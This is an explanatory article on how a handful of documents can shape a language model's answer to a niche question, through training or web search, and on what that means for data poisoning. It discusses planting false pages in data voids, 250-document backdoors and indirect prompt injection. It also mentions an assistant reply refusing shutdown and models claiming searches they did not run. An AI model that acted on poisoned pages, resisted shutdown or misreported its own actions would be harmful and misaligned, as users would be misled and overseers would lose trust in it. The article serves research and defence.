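# How few documents can shape a language model's answer to a niche question, and what this means for data poisoning

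## How documents reach a model's answer, and what the question asks

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers build these models from enormous collections of text, and products such as ChatGPT and Claude let people chat with them, often with web search attached. Some of the questions people ask are niche, meaning that very few documents in the training data or on the web address them. The answers often read as fluently as answers about the French Revolution. If a handful of web pages can determine the answer to a niche question, then perhaps one person can too, by writing those pages. Security researchers call it data poisoning when someone places documents where a model will learn from them or retrieve them, in order to change its output.

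In an invented example, a bell foundry in the town of Hallowby closed in 1911, and someone asks a chatbot why. Three web pages discuss the closure: one by the local history society, a blog post by a bell-ringer who had read the society's page, and a scanned parish newsletter. According to all three, the casting pit flooded and the owner, Edith Marl, sold her bell patterns to a maker of ships' fittings. The chatbot replies that the foundry closed after a flood in the casting pit. It could have produced that answer in two different ways.

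### The training route

On the training route, a document affects the answer because developers trained the model on it, which changed the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns input text into a prediction, and a large model has billions of them. Developers set most of them during pretraining. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model predicts each token from those before it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", where the model's early guesses are largely random and improve with training.

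The improvement comes from a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave "flooded" a probability of one in a thousand after "the casting pit", the penalty is about 6.9; at one in two it would be about 0.7. After each batch of text, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. OpenAI says its models keep no copies of the text they process, only the adjusted weights. OpenAI is describing its own product, and it concedes in a separate explainer that models may occasionally repeat widely quoted content, though the Hallowby pages are not widely quoted.

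The pages also have to get into the collection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers filter out material they consider harmful and remove duplicates. Developers might remove the bell-ringer's post as a near copy of the society's page, and the newsletter might be an image with no readable text. The training data can easily end up with only one of the three pages, or none.

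Suppose all three survive. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* puts its datasets at "trillions of tokens", including images and sound. If the Hallowby pages run to 3,000 tokens and the whole collection to 3 trillion, the pages make up one token in a billion, and training on all the other text changes the same weights. Some of that text helps, such as histories of other foundries, but far more writing blames cheap competition for the end of small workshops than blames water, which makes the model less likely to answer "water". Dilution is the weakening of a text's effect as the amount of other training data grows.

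Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then refine it in post-training. This includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as questions paired with good answers. Another part of post-training rewards the model for outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. Much of the model's habit of replying in full, orderly paragraphs, whatever the question, comes from post-training. Documents can also reach the model at this stage, among far fewer texts than in pretraining. Because one page is a larger share of a fine-tuning set of a few thousand texts, an effect that researchers measure in fine-tuning may shrink or vanish in pretraining.

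Once the product is live, the model's weights stay fixed until the developer updates the model. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison quotes an Anthropic engineer named Clinton, who described the deployed Claude 3 as a static file that never changes after the servers have loaded it. Processing a web page during a conversation is therefore different from training on it.

### The search route

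On the search route, a document affects the answer because the system retrieves it and places it in the prompt when the user asks the question. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write: the question, the developer's standing instructions, and any text the system has retrieved. Retrieval requires software besides the model. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

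ChatGPT may search the web on its own when a question would benefit from current information. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, and may send narrower ones after seeing the first results. In its example, a researcher's question about new cancer drugs that target a molecule called CCR8 becomes "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". OpenAI's developer documentation also lists actions for opening a page and searching within it. The Hallowby question might become "Hallowby bell foundry closure 1911". Because only three pages on the web are relevant, all three may well end up in the prompt.

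The model can then copy the answer easily, because the sentence about the casting pit is in its input word for word. Most current models use a mechanism called attention, which gives more influence to the parts of the input that bear on the next word. Attention can carry the name "Edith Marl" from the prompt into the answer without any change to the weights. Other pages on the web do not interfere unless the search returned them too. On this route, pages compete earlier, when the search results are ranked, and there is hardly any competition for Hallowby.

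Retrieval still does not guarantee that a page shapes the answer. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, distinguish four outcomes. A page is *used* if its content appears in the answer without a link, *cited* if both content and link appear, *listed* if only the link appears, and *absent* if neither does. These distinctions matter when tracing an answer back to its source, because a link under a paragraph does not show that the paragraph came from the linked page.

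A website owner can allow one route and block the other. OpenAI runs one crawler, GPTBot, to collect possible training material and another, OAI-SearchBot, for search. A site can allow or block each independently, though OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes if the site allows both. Anthropic also separates its training crawler, ClaudeBot, from two other robots, one for search and one for fetching pages at a user's request. The history society's page could appear in search answers within days of being posted and never enter any model's training data.

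### Counts, rates and voids

"Three pages" is a document count, the absolute number of relevant documents or, in an attack, of planted ones. An exposure is one occasion in training when the model processes a text stating a given fact. If developers train on their collection twice, the three pages give six exposures to the story of the flood, or four if de-duplication has removed the blog post.

The poisoning rate is the share of planted documents in the training data, or *k/N* for *k* planted documents among *N* in total. A hundred planted documents make up 0.01% of a collection of one million and 0.00001% of a collection of one billion. If an attack works only above some fixed rate *r*, the attacker needs *rN* documents, so a collection ten times larger requires ten times as many. But if a fixed number of documents is enough, the size of the collection gives no protection.

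Attacks also differ in what they plant. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger string, and researchers have planted one with 250 documents. False-claim poisoning plants an untrue statement, such as that Edith Marl burned the foundry down for the insurance, which the model repeats in answer to ordinary questions, with no trigger. The number of documents needed for one attack can't be assumed to hold for the other. A trigger made of nonsense characters occurs nowhere else in the training data, so no other text weakens its effect, whereas a false claim competes with any true text on the subject.

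Writers use "poisoning" in different ways. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, has separate entries for data poisoning, backdoor poisoning and targeted poisoning, and lists indirect prompt injection apart from all three. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the system will retrieve. A false web page about Hallowby contains no instructions, but if a chatbot finds it by searching and repeats it believably, the page has poisoned the answer without changing the model's weights.

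The term "data void" predates today's chatbots. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined it for a weakness in web search. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, his co-author danah boyd recalls that in 2016 the two of them were watching people on online forums discuss how to dominate Google by capturing terms that hardly anyone used. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines data voids as search terms for which the available relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Its plainest example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of roughly 500 people. Almost nobody searched for the name, and although search engines reported tens of thousands of results, most of the first page was automatic listings from weather, property and directory sites. Golebiewski and boyd judged that someone could reach the front page fairly easily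 by creating new pages with the town's name and doing a little search optimization. Other voids open suddenly, when a shooting makes an obscure place name a popular search before reporters have published anything reliable.

Designers built the search engines of that period to return something, boyd adds, and the engines never reported that there was too little information. A chatbot that searches has the same weakness, and Guerra and colleagues argue that it is worse in one respect, because its finished paragraph hides the odd mix of blogs and fringe forums that a page of search results would show.

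A niche question is not quite the same as a data void. Only three pages cover Hallowby, but if the history society did its work properly, those pages are reliable and there is no void. A loaded political phrase may have a data void even when thousands of pages use it, because nearly all of them come from one faction.

### The inference in four steps

A user who gets a good answer about Hallowby, and then discovers how little anyone has written about it, may reason as follows:

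1. The model answers a niche question coherently.
2. Few documents on the subject exist.
3. So those few documents produced the answer.
4. So whoever writes such documents controls the answer.

The conclusion is alarming and it may be right in some cases. But the argument runs together claims that need quite different evidence.

An answer is coherent if its parts fit together and the account stays much the same when the user rephrases the question. Rephrasing matters because, as OpenAI notes, chance plays a part in generation and the same question may yield different answers. Repeated questioning can establish coherence but not accuracy, because models also fabricate fluently. A sensible control is to ask about a second foundry for which no pages exist. If the model explains that foundry's closure just as smoothly, a smooth answer about Hallowby is not evidence that any document shaped it.

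Showing that few documents exist requires a count in the right collection, which is the search provider's index for the search route and the training data for the training route. A quick web search is a poor substitute for the training data because it will include pages that the developer filtered out and miss material that the developer has from elsewhere. Besides the public internet, OpenAI lists partner companies, users, human trainers and its own researchers as sources. If the training data included a digitised trade journal with forty articles on the Hallowby foundry, a count based on a web search could be far too low. OpenAI's summary for California lists broad types of source but no individual documents, so outsiders cannot check what the training data contains. They can count documents only in collections that developers have opened to inspection, and then argue that closed ones are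 similar.

The question is difficult mainly because "produced" is a causal claim: without those three pages, the answer would have been different. A model with no Hallowby page in its training data could still answer that the foundry closed because of rising costs and cheaper rivals, since many such businesses close for those reasons. The user may also have supplied the answer in the question ("was it the flood?"). Researchers can separate these explanations with a marker, an arbitrary invented detail that shows where an answer came from because nobody could guess it. The sale of the patterns to a maker of ships' fittings is much harder to guess than "competition". The strongest evidence on the training route comes from researchers who put such details into the training data of one model, leave them out of an otherwise identical one, and compare the answers. On the search route, they can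 add or remove a page and ask again, or inspect what the system retrieved. Citations are of limited help, since OpenAI warns that they can be incomplete or incorrect.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues compare two explanations for why chatbots repeat Russian disinformation: data voids and "LLM grooming", the deliberate seeding of false claims in the hope that they enter training data. They could not rule out a third explanation, that the chatbots fabricated the claims, but they think it unlikely that different chatbots would fabricate the same thing. Agreement between chatbots is persuasive evidence against fabrication when a claim is strange and specific, but not when it is guessable, because models trained on similar text can make the same guess.

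Even if the three existing pages caused the answer, a newcomer might not be able to control it by adding pages. To work through training, the new pages have to reach the developer before training, survive the filters, and have an effect that post-training does not remove. To work through search, they have to rank, and OpenAI does not guarantee any site a placement. Guerra and colleagues, whose planted pages have entered live chatbot answers, list the user's exact wording and the system's internal retrieval and ranking among the things an attacker does not control. Mannino, Garcia and colleagues, in *Data Void Exploits*, model a data void as a game in which one side adds misleading pages, the other adds corrections, and each tries to outrank the other. An attacker who publishes misleading pages about Hallowby may later have to compete with corrections from a history society.

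"Controls" also covers different degrees of success. A chatbot might state the insurance fire as fact, report it as an unverified rumour, or link to the page while rejecting its claim. To give direct evidence on this last step, an experiment must plant a chosen false claim, compare the answer with one from an unpoisoned system, and record how the answer treats the claim. Audits of live chatbots show how often thinly sourced claims turn up, but usually don't show which route those claims took to the answer.

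## Document counts in real corpora and tracing answers to their sources

Showing that a few documents produced an answer through training requires first counting those documents in the training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, made such counts for several public collections of training text. The models they tested are now old. The largest one with public training data, BLOOM-176B, had 176 billion parameters (weights).

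### Counting by linked names

The researchers took trivia questions from two standard sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and had the models answer them from their weights alone. They found the training documents relevant to each question with entity linking, software that matches each name in a text to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as the same poet. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

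A document can name both Dante and Florence without saying that Dante was born there. The researchers read one randomly chosen document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question, while another 27% contained something relevant. A count of ten may therefore include only three or four documents that give the answer. The method also suits questions whose answer is a name. A question like "Why did the Hallowby foundry close?" has no obvious second entity to search for.

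BLOOM-176B correctly answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had around ten relevant documents in its training data, and more than 55% of those that had around ten thousand. This gap probably doesn't arise because obscure questions are harder, since people given the relevant Wikipedia text scored highest on the Natural Questions items with the fewest relevant documents.

Some of the 25% may be lucky guesses, so the figure doesn't prove that ten documents are sometimes enough. Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question with a count of zero, reasonably assuming that a zero probably meant a linking error. That leaves no score for questions with no documents to compare it with.

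To get causal evidence, the researchers trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web text. They then picked 100 questions from each band of document counts (one to ten, ten to a hundred, and so on), deleted every document relevant to any of them, which removed about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but about the same on questions that had had few, because the first model was already poor at those. The experiment is therefore good evidence that documents matter for well-covered questions, but it provides very little evidence about niche ones.

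The study's best-known number is an extrapolation. For Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the researchers plotted the accuracy of BLOOM models against the logarithm of their size and fitted a straight line (R² = 0.98). Extending the line suggests that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ (one quintillion) parameters to match the accuracy of people, or of a strong system trained for the task. The paper's introduction gives one quadrillion, a thousand times fewer, and estimates this far outside the data can easily differ by that much.

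### How the extrapolation has fared

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) comes closest to an update, with a test of 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Across 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy again rose linearly with the logarithm of size, by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Newer models did not do measurably better than older ones of the same size.

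So the old trend has kept its shape, but its far end looks much less reliable. The sixth tier shows this. It consists of questions that Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters, got wrong and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got right. Among open models, accuracy on this tier rises by only 7.7 points per tenfold increase in size, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scores 16.5%. At that rate, a model would need about six quintillion parameters to score 67%. GPT-5.5 scores 67.4%. OpenAI does not publish its size, but Li estimates it at roughly 5 trillion parameters, with an upper bound of 15 trillion.

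Li models accuracy within a tier as an S-shaped curve, which stays low until models reach a certain size and then climbs steeply. Extending a straight line from the low part of such a curve gives absurdly large model sizes. Part of the flatness in this tier is an artefact, since it consists of questions that a large open model had failed, but the BLOOM line may well overestimate size for the same reason. Accuracy also depends on factors other than size. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 16.5% to 46.4% on this tier when it wrote out intermediate reasoning before answering.

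Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, offer an explanation for gains of this kind. They tested separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can recall that fact when asked. To test storage, they gave the model the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and had it either continue the text or answer a question placed at that point. They counted the fact as encoded if most of the model's eight attempts at either task were right. To test recall, they asked questions without the surrounding text. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the encoded facts, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning before answering raised its recall of rare facts by about 20 points.

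A wrong answer to a direct question is therefore weak evidence that the model stored nothing from the relevant documents. The accuracies that Kandpal and colleagues measured may understate what their models had stored. But Calderon and colleagues used "rare" to mean seldom viewed on Wikipedia. Developers probably favour Wikipedia as training data, so 94.5% is an unsafe estimate for facts from a source such as a parish newsletter.

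Smaller models are still less accurate on obscure subjects. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), the factuality score of a Llama model's long answers fell from 0.58 for well-known rivers to 0.25 for obscure ones, and from 0.72 to 0.43 for disasters. *LLMpedia* (2026) reports a more favorable result from about a million encyclopedia articles that GPT-5-mini wrote. In a sample of articles on subjects that Wikipedia lacks, where the web yielded usable evidence, it supported 57.6% of the claims, contradicted 0.6%, and left 41.8% unverifiable. *LLMpedia* treats the unverifiable claims as a gap in coverage rather than as hallucination. That seems generous, because if a model invents a detail about an obscure subject, there will usually be no page to contradict it.

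None of these measurements repeats the original test with document counts. Li set the tiers according to which reference models succeeded, so a tier-six score cannot be converted into a number of documents. On the seventh tier, even the strongest models tested reached only 22% to 28%, and Li attributes part of that to lucky or half-informed guesses. The quintillion-parameter figure is a poor guide to what large models can recall, but there is no replacement figure for how many documents a model needs to recall a niche fact.

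The number of relevant training documents matters far less when a model can search. Kandpal and colleagues found that models no longer did badly on rare questions once the prompt contained three Wikipedia paragraphs from a simple keyword search. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a smaller model with search substantially outperformed a larger one without it on short factual questions.

### Why a count can mislead

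Suppose an entity linker finds three documents in an open corpus that name both Hallowby's foundry and Edith Marl. The number of documents that connect the two could be higher, because the linker would miss one that mentions only "the old works by the river" and "its last owner". It could also be lower, if two of the three merely list both names in an index of local businesses.

Copies also complicate the count. If thirty sites have republished the society's page, the corpus contains thirty documents from one source, and the page may have appeared thirty times in the model's training. The number of exposures matters for learning, but someone who wants to know how many independent people vouch for the flood should count one. De-duplication may miss machine-reworded copies, which many low-quality sites publish. An entity count will probably find them because the names survive, but a search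 for matching sentences probably won't.

A document count can also miss translations, which is harder to notice. Kandpal and colleagues counted only the English part of BLOOM's training data, although the model had learned from other languages too, and they left open whether facts carry over between languages. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) later looked for the documents that most affected a model's factual answers. Those that contained the answer were often in another language, such as Spanish or Portuguese. An English-only count might find three documents and miss a dozen in Welsh.

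GPT-3's training data is not public, so Kandpal and colleagues estimated its document counts by scaling up those from a public collection. They put the results in an appendix with a warning. The approach has some support, because when they ranked the TriviaQA questions by document count in five collections, the rankings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. If one corpus covers Dante more than it covers some minor poet, others will too. But TriviaQA questions are mostly about things that appear in a hundred to a hundred thousand documents. Agreement over that range doesn't show whether a closed corpus has three documents on the Hallowby foundry, or forty, or none.

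### Where a coherent answer can come from

Even a correct count of three documents would not show that they produced the answer. When a chatbot replies that the foundry closed after a flood in the casting pit, it may be recalling the pages from training. It may instead be composing the answer from general knowledge, since foundries often stood near rivers and water in a casting pit is a serious hazard. It may also be making a fluent guess based only on what such sentences usually look like. Or the system may have searched the web without telling the user, in which case the three pages did produce the answer, but through the search rather than through training.

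A reader often can't tell real details from invented ones. Li has for years asked new models about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university whose challenges have unusual titles. In May 2024, GPT-4o could say that the contest existed but invented the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real titles from the 2023 contest. Both answers would have looked plausible to a reader who didn't have the official list.

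Undisclosed search is the easiest explanation to test. A researcher can run an open-weight model on a machine with no internet connection, or use a developer interface with the search tool switched off, though the second method relies on the provider's settings working as described. If the answer disappears without search, the weights alone were not enough to produce it. If the answer remains, the model can produce it without search, but the chatbot may still have searched the first time. It is harder to write a question that only search could answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) abandoned collecting questions whose answers are certain to be missing from training data, because models differ in their data and cutoff dates. A model's own account of whether it searched is not reliable evidence either. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) put more than 100 niche questions to reasoning models and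 tabulated their unwanted behaviours. One category, "Hallu Search", apparently covers models that write as though they had run a search.

### Removing documents and matching text

Retraining without the documents is the most direct test of recall because it measures whether they caused the answer. It also takes the most compute, and the C4 experiment shows that it is weak at low document counts. For Hallowby, a useful test would start with a model that answers correctly, remove only the three pages from its training data, and train again. Both runs should be repeated several times, since chance in training could change a single answer. Developers can also test the effect of adding documents. For *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, they found web pages relevant to benchmark questions and confirmed through training experiments that adding the pages raised factual scores. This shows that targeted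 pages can help, but not how many copies or exposures are needed.

Matching text takes far less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that compares answers from the open OLMo models with all of their training data, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the data. To select the most distinctive, it multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps those with the lowest products, which are long or unusual phrases. Then it retrieves up to ten documents for each phrase and ranks them by how much vocabulary they share with the question and answer. This takes about 4.5 seconds per answer because the researchers sorted every position in the corpus in advance, alphabetically by the text that starts there.

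Many of the matches are only loosely related to the answer. On a relevance scale from 0 to 3, with GPT-4o as the judge, the first document shown averaged 1.82 and the first five averaged 1.50. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer. Even if a page contains the exact words "the foundry closed in 1911", a model could write them without having learned them from that page.

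The absence of a match proves even less, since a model can recall a fact in new words. Small changes to the text can also defeat the method. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could find the originals of code snippets after their variables were renamed. It did well on stretches of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On stretches longer than 15 tokens, each new name broke the match, and the true source no longer ranked first. Although this test used code, rewriting a web page would break up long matches in much the same way.

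### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing or adding a document without retraining. Imagine giving one training document *z* slightly more weight than the rest, so that the model's weights θ settle at slightly different values. The influence of *z* is the rate at which the log-probability of the answer, *f*, changes as that extra weight grows from zero:

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

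Here *L* is the training penalty on the document, and −∇L is the direction in which the document pushes the weights. ∇f is the direction that makes the answer more probable. *H* describes how sharply the penalty on the whole training set curves as the weights move, so its inverse damps any movement that would sharply raise the penalty on the other data. A document has a large positive influence if its push, after this correction, points in the direction that makes the answer more probable.

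With billions of weights, nobody can compute *H* exactly. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, developed an approximation that works for models of up to 52 billion parameters. They found that influence was usually spread over many training sequences. In larger models, the connection between the influential sequences and the model's output was also more abstract. For example, they took a reply in which a fine-tuned AI assistant refused to be shut down, and estimated which training sequences made it more probable in pretrained models of two sizes. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top sequences merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a scene from a novel in which a lonely computer pleads with its crew to stay.

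Three pages could still decide an answer about a bell foundry, because stating a fact is a different kind of output from a plea to stay switched on. Ruis and colleagues compared facts with reasoning directly. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, for 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. Documents that helped with one slope calculation tended to help with the others, while factual questions mostly depended on different documents from one another. Among the 500 most influential documents, they found the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger, compared with 7.4% and zero for the mathematical questions.

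The contrast suggests a way to tell recall from composition. Recall would be the better explanation for the Hallowby answer if the three pages influenced it most, and composition would be the better explanation if the most influential documents were general histories of foundries that also influenced answers about other foundries.

In practice, the three pages would probably not be in the sample. Ranking the full training data for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining the model, so Ruis and colleagues searched only 2.5 billion tokens. Drawing 5 million documents at random from the 3.1 billion in OLMo's pretraining data would give about a 0.5% chance of including at least one of three particular pages. Ruis and colleagues suspect that the larger model's lower figure reflects its more niche questions, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened.

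Both studies' estimates are also limited because they ignore the effect of fine-tuning data and cover only some of each model's weights. Grosse and colleagues caution that the method approximates small changes around the trained model and may miss larger reorganisations during training. Ruis and colleagues checked their version against actual retraining on a smaller scale, and found that removing highly ranked documents from a fine-tuning set hurt accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

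Grosse and colleagues found that a training sequence had almost no influence unless the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. A page that opens "Flooding in the casting pit closed the Hallowby foundry" might therefore have little effect on a model's answer when the question names the foundry and asks why it closed. Calderon and colleagues found a milder effect of order in newer models. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when it reversed that order. A multiple-choice format removed the disadvantage.

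### Invented terms and markers

Asking about something that does not exist tests whether a model will guess fluently. Baxi (2025), in *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)*, used this method in five-turn conversations with nine models. An interviewing model prompts for the main idea of a concept, then an example, then a checkable detail. In the fourth turn it introduces a fabrication, such as an invented professor at an invented institute or a nonexistent "Mercer-Higgins exception" in ethics. The fifth turn tests whether the model being interviewed will elaborate on the fabrication. Baxi reports that the factual accuracy score fell below one half at the fabrication in 18% of conversations.

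This confirms that a model can give a fluent answer that isn't based on any document, though the test used eight famous concepts, including natural selection and recursion, and may understate the problem for niche subjects. A model may also accept a false premise because the user stated it, even if it would not have invented the same thing in reply to an open question. The overall ranking of models deserves little weight because its formula divides by a measure of accuracy, and models that handled the fabrication better tended to get a lower "robustness" score. Even if a model readily elaborates on an invented professor, that can't show that its answer about a real foundry was a guess.

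Markers deal with guessing more directly, because the chance of guessing one correctly can be calculated. Li notes that a founding year between 1500 and 2025 has about 500 possible values, or roughly 9 bits of information, so a blind guess would be right about once in 500 tries. For a Victorian-sounding foundry, the plausible range is perhaps 100 years, so a correct date is weaker evidence against guessing. Two unrelated markers, each with a 1-in-500 chance, would both appear by luck about once in 250,000 tries.

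Separately trained chatbots can fabricate the same answer, but this is uncommon. Successive GPT-5 releases, which Li's analysis classes as separately retrained, gave the same wrong answer to rare-fact questions at a rate below 0.10. Models that share weights agree on wrong answers more often, so a matching answer from two of them should not count as independent confirmation.

A marker in an answer can rule out composition and guessing, but it doesn't show whether the model learned the page in training or the system had just retrieved it through search. Researchers have put markers in live web pages to test whether content reaches answers through search. To test whether it reaches them through training, they also have to turn search off.

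## What theory predicts for facts seen only a few times

Outsiders can't retrain a leading company's model to test whether three pages were enough to teach it why the Hallowby foundry closed. Researchers have instead proved theorems about idealised models and measured how small models store invented facts. Their results give some predictions for rare facts that depend heavily on the assumptions.

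### Facts that appear exactly once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved a lower limit on how often certain models state falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Both proofs concern arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern.

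Imagine a training set of *N* statements, each giving one person's birthday. A singleton is a person who appears in exactly one of them, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by *N*:

sr = |S| / N

The singleton rate estimates how often the next statement will be about someone missing from the training data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If we remove one of the *N* statements at random, the chance that its subject appears nowhere else is exactly the singleton rate, so a new statement from the same source should be about an unseen person roughly that often.

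A model has no basis for preferring any of the 365 possible dates for an unseen person. If it names one, it will nearly always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

*E* is the number of wrong answers available for each question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term containing *N* allows for chance in which statements reached the training set. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. For the set of answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/*E*, δ is the gap between how often the model produces them and how often they occur in the training text. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large because the training text usually gives a date.

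Suppose there are 10 million birthday statements and 2 million singletons, so sr is 0.2. The term 2/*E* is about 0.005 and the allowance for luck is about 0.042. A perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0) must be wrong at least 15% of the time. With a billion statements and the same singleton rate, the minimum rises to 19%. With fewer than about 300,000 statements, the allowance for luck exceeds 0.2, so the bound gives no information.

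The proof compares writing an answer with the easier task of recognising a correct one. In the recognition task, the model classifies an equal mix of true statements and random errors, accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/*E*. Apart from the small correction terms, its error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate in classifying. For unseen people, no classifier can have an error rate below 50%, so nearly all the dates the model writes for them are wrong.

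The theorem doesn't show that models get singleton facts wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated algorithm has an error rate of at most about 20.4% in the example with 10 million statements. A model that remembers every birthday it has seen even once and guesses the rest at random should have roughly that error rate. All of its errors would be about people it had never seen, and the number of singletons only helps to estimate how many such people there are.

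So the bound doesn't limit how well a model can answer about Hallowby, which has three pages about it. Kalai and Vempala say there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that tend to appear more than once. Their example is references to books and articles, which models have notoriously invented even though most publications are listed in several places. They suggest that limited storage may be one of the causes.

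### Where the bound does not apply

The argument fails for facts that a model can infer from other facts. Kalai and colleagues assume that the correct answer to each question is random and independent of all the others. If there is a pattern, a classifier can do better than chance on statements it has never seen, and the proof no longer holds. For example, nobody needs to have read that 572 is less than 120,523 to know it. Kalai and Vempala make the same exception in their example of what people had for lunch. The bound covers most lunches, but not those of someone who eats the same thing in the same place every day.

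Models do make some inferences of this kind. In *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, He, Wang and Wang (2024) trained models on 46 million facts from Wikidata and then asked about facts missing from the database. The models inferred some of them, and were better at chaining two relations than at reversing one.

In the Hallowby story, the assumption roughly fits the details that could serve as markers, but not the cause of closure, which is easier to guess.

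Kalai and Vempala also assume that the training data contains no falsehoods, which data poisoning violates by definition. Their theorem covers errors that a model makes up, whereas a poisoned model repeats an error from its training data. Kalai and colleagues discuss repeated errors separately, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", but do not analyze them formally.

The 15% above depends on the sharper 2025 version of the bound. In the 2023 version, the correction for the number of wrong answers is 300 times the ratio of true to false statements. For birthdays that is 300/364, or 0.82, which is far larger than a singleton rate of 0.2. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a variant of the original bound with weaker assumptions becomes uninformative once the training set is large enough relative to the number of possible unseen statements. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts,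 and Miscalibration*, tried to turn the bound into a formula with fixed coefficients, but the coefficients varied so much with the model and the data that they kept only the qualitative relationship. They also found that deliberately miscalibrating a model, so that it put more probability on facts it had learned well, reduced hallucination.

Post-training can have a similar effect, so the bound applies only to base models. A chatbot could in principle decline every question about an unseen foundry. But Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", which rewards developers for building models that guess. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

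### How much a model can store

A model might see a fact and still fail to retain it because it lacks the capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity by training models on invented biographies. Most of the models followed the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. Each biography gave randomly chosen details such as a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. A biography contains 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. Allen-Zhu and Li used the accuracy of each model's predictions to calculate the minimum number of bits that its weights had to contain.

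The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. Li cites a later estimate by other researchers of about 3.6 bits for similar models. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. One biography would take up only 24 parameters. A lack of space alone therefore can't explain why a model with a trillion parameters doesn't store facts about the Hallowby foundry.

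Extrapolating from 1,000 and 100 exposures down to three would be unsafe, because those models trained only on the facts under test. In another experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, seven-eighths of the training text consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, far too many to learn. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the capacity for useful facts was 20 times lower than with 100 exposures and none of the extra biographies. Compared with that same baseline, capacity was 3 times lower at 300 exposures and 1.3 times lower at 1,000.

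When the junk instead covered only 1,000 people repeatedly, it did no harm. Dilution therefore depends on the content of the other text as well as its amount. For example, a million product serial numbers may interfere more with facts about Hallowby than a million retellings of the French Revolution would.

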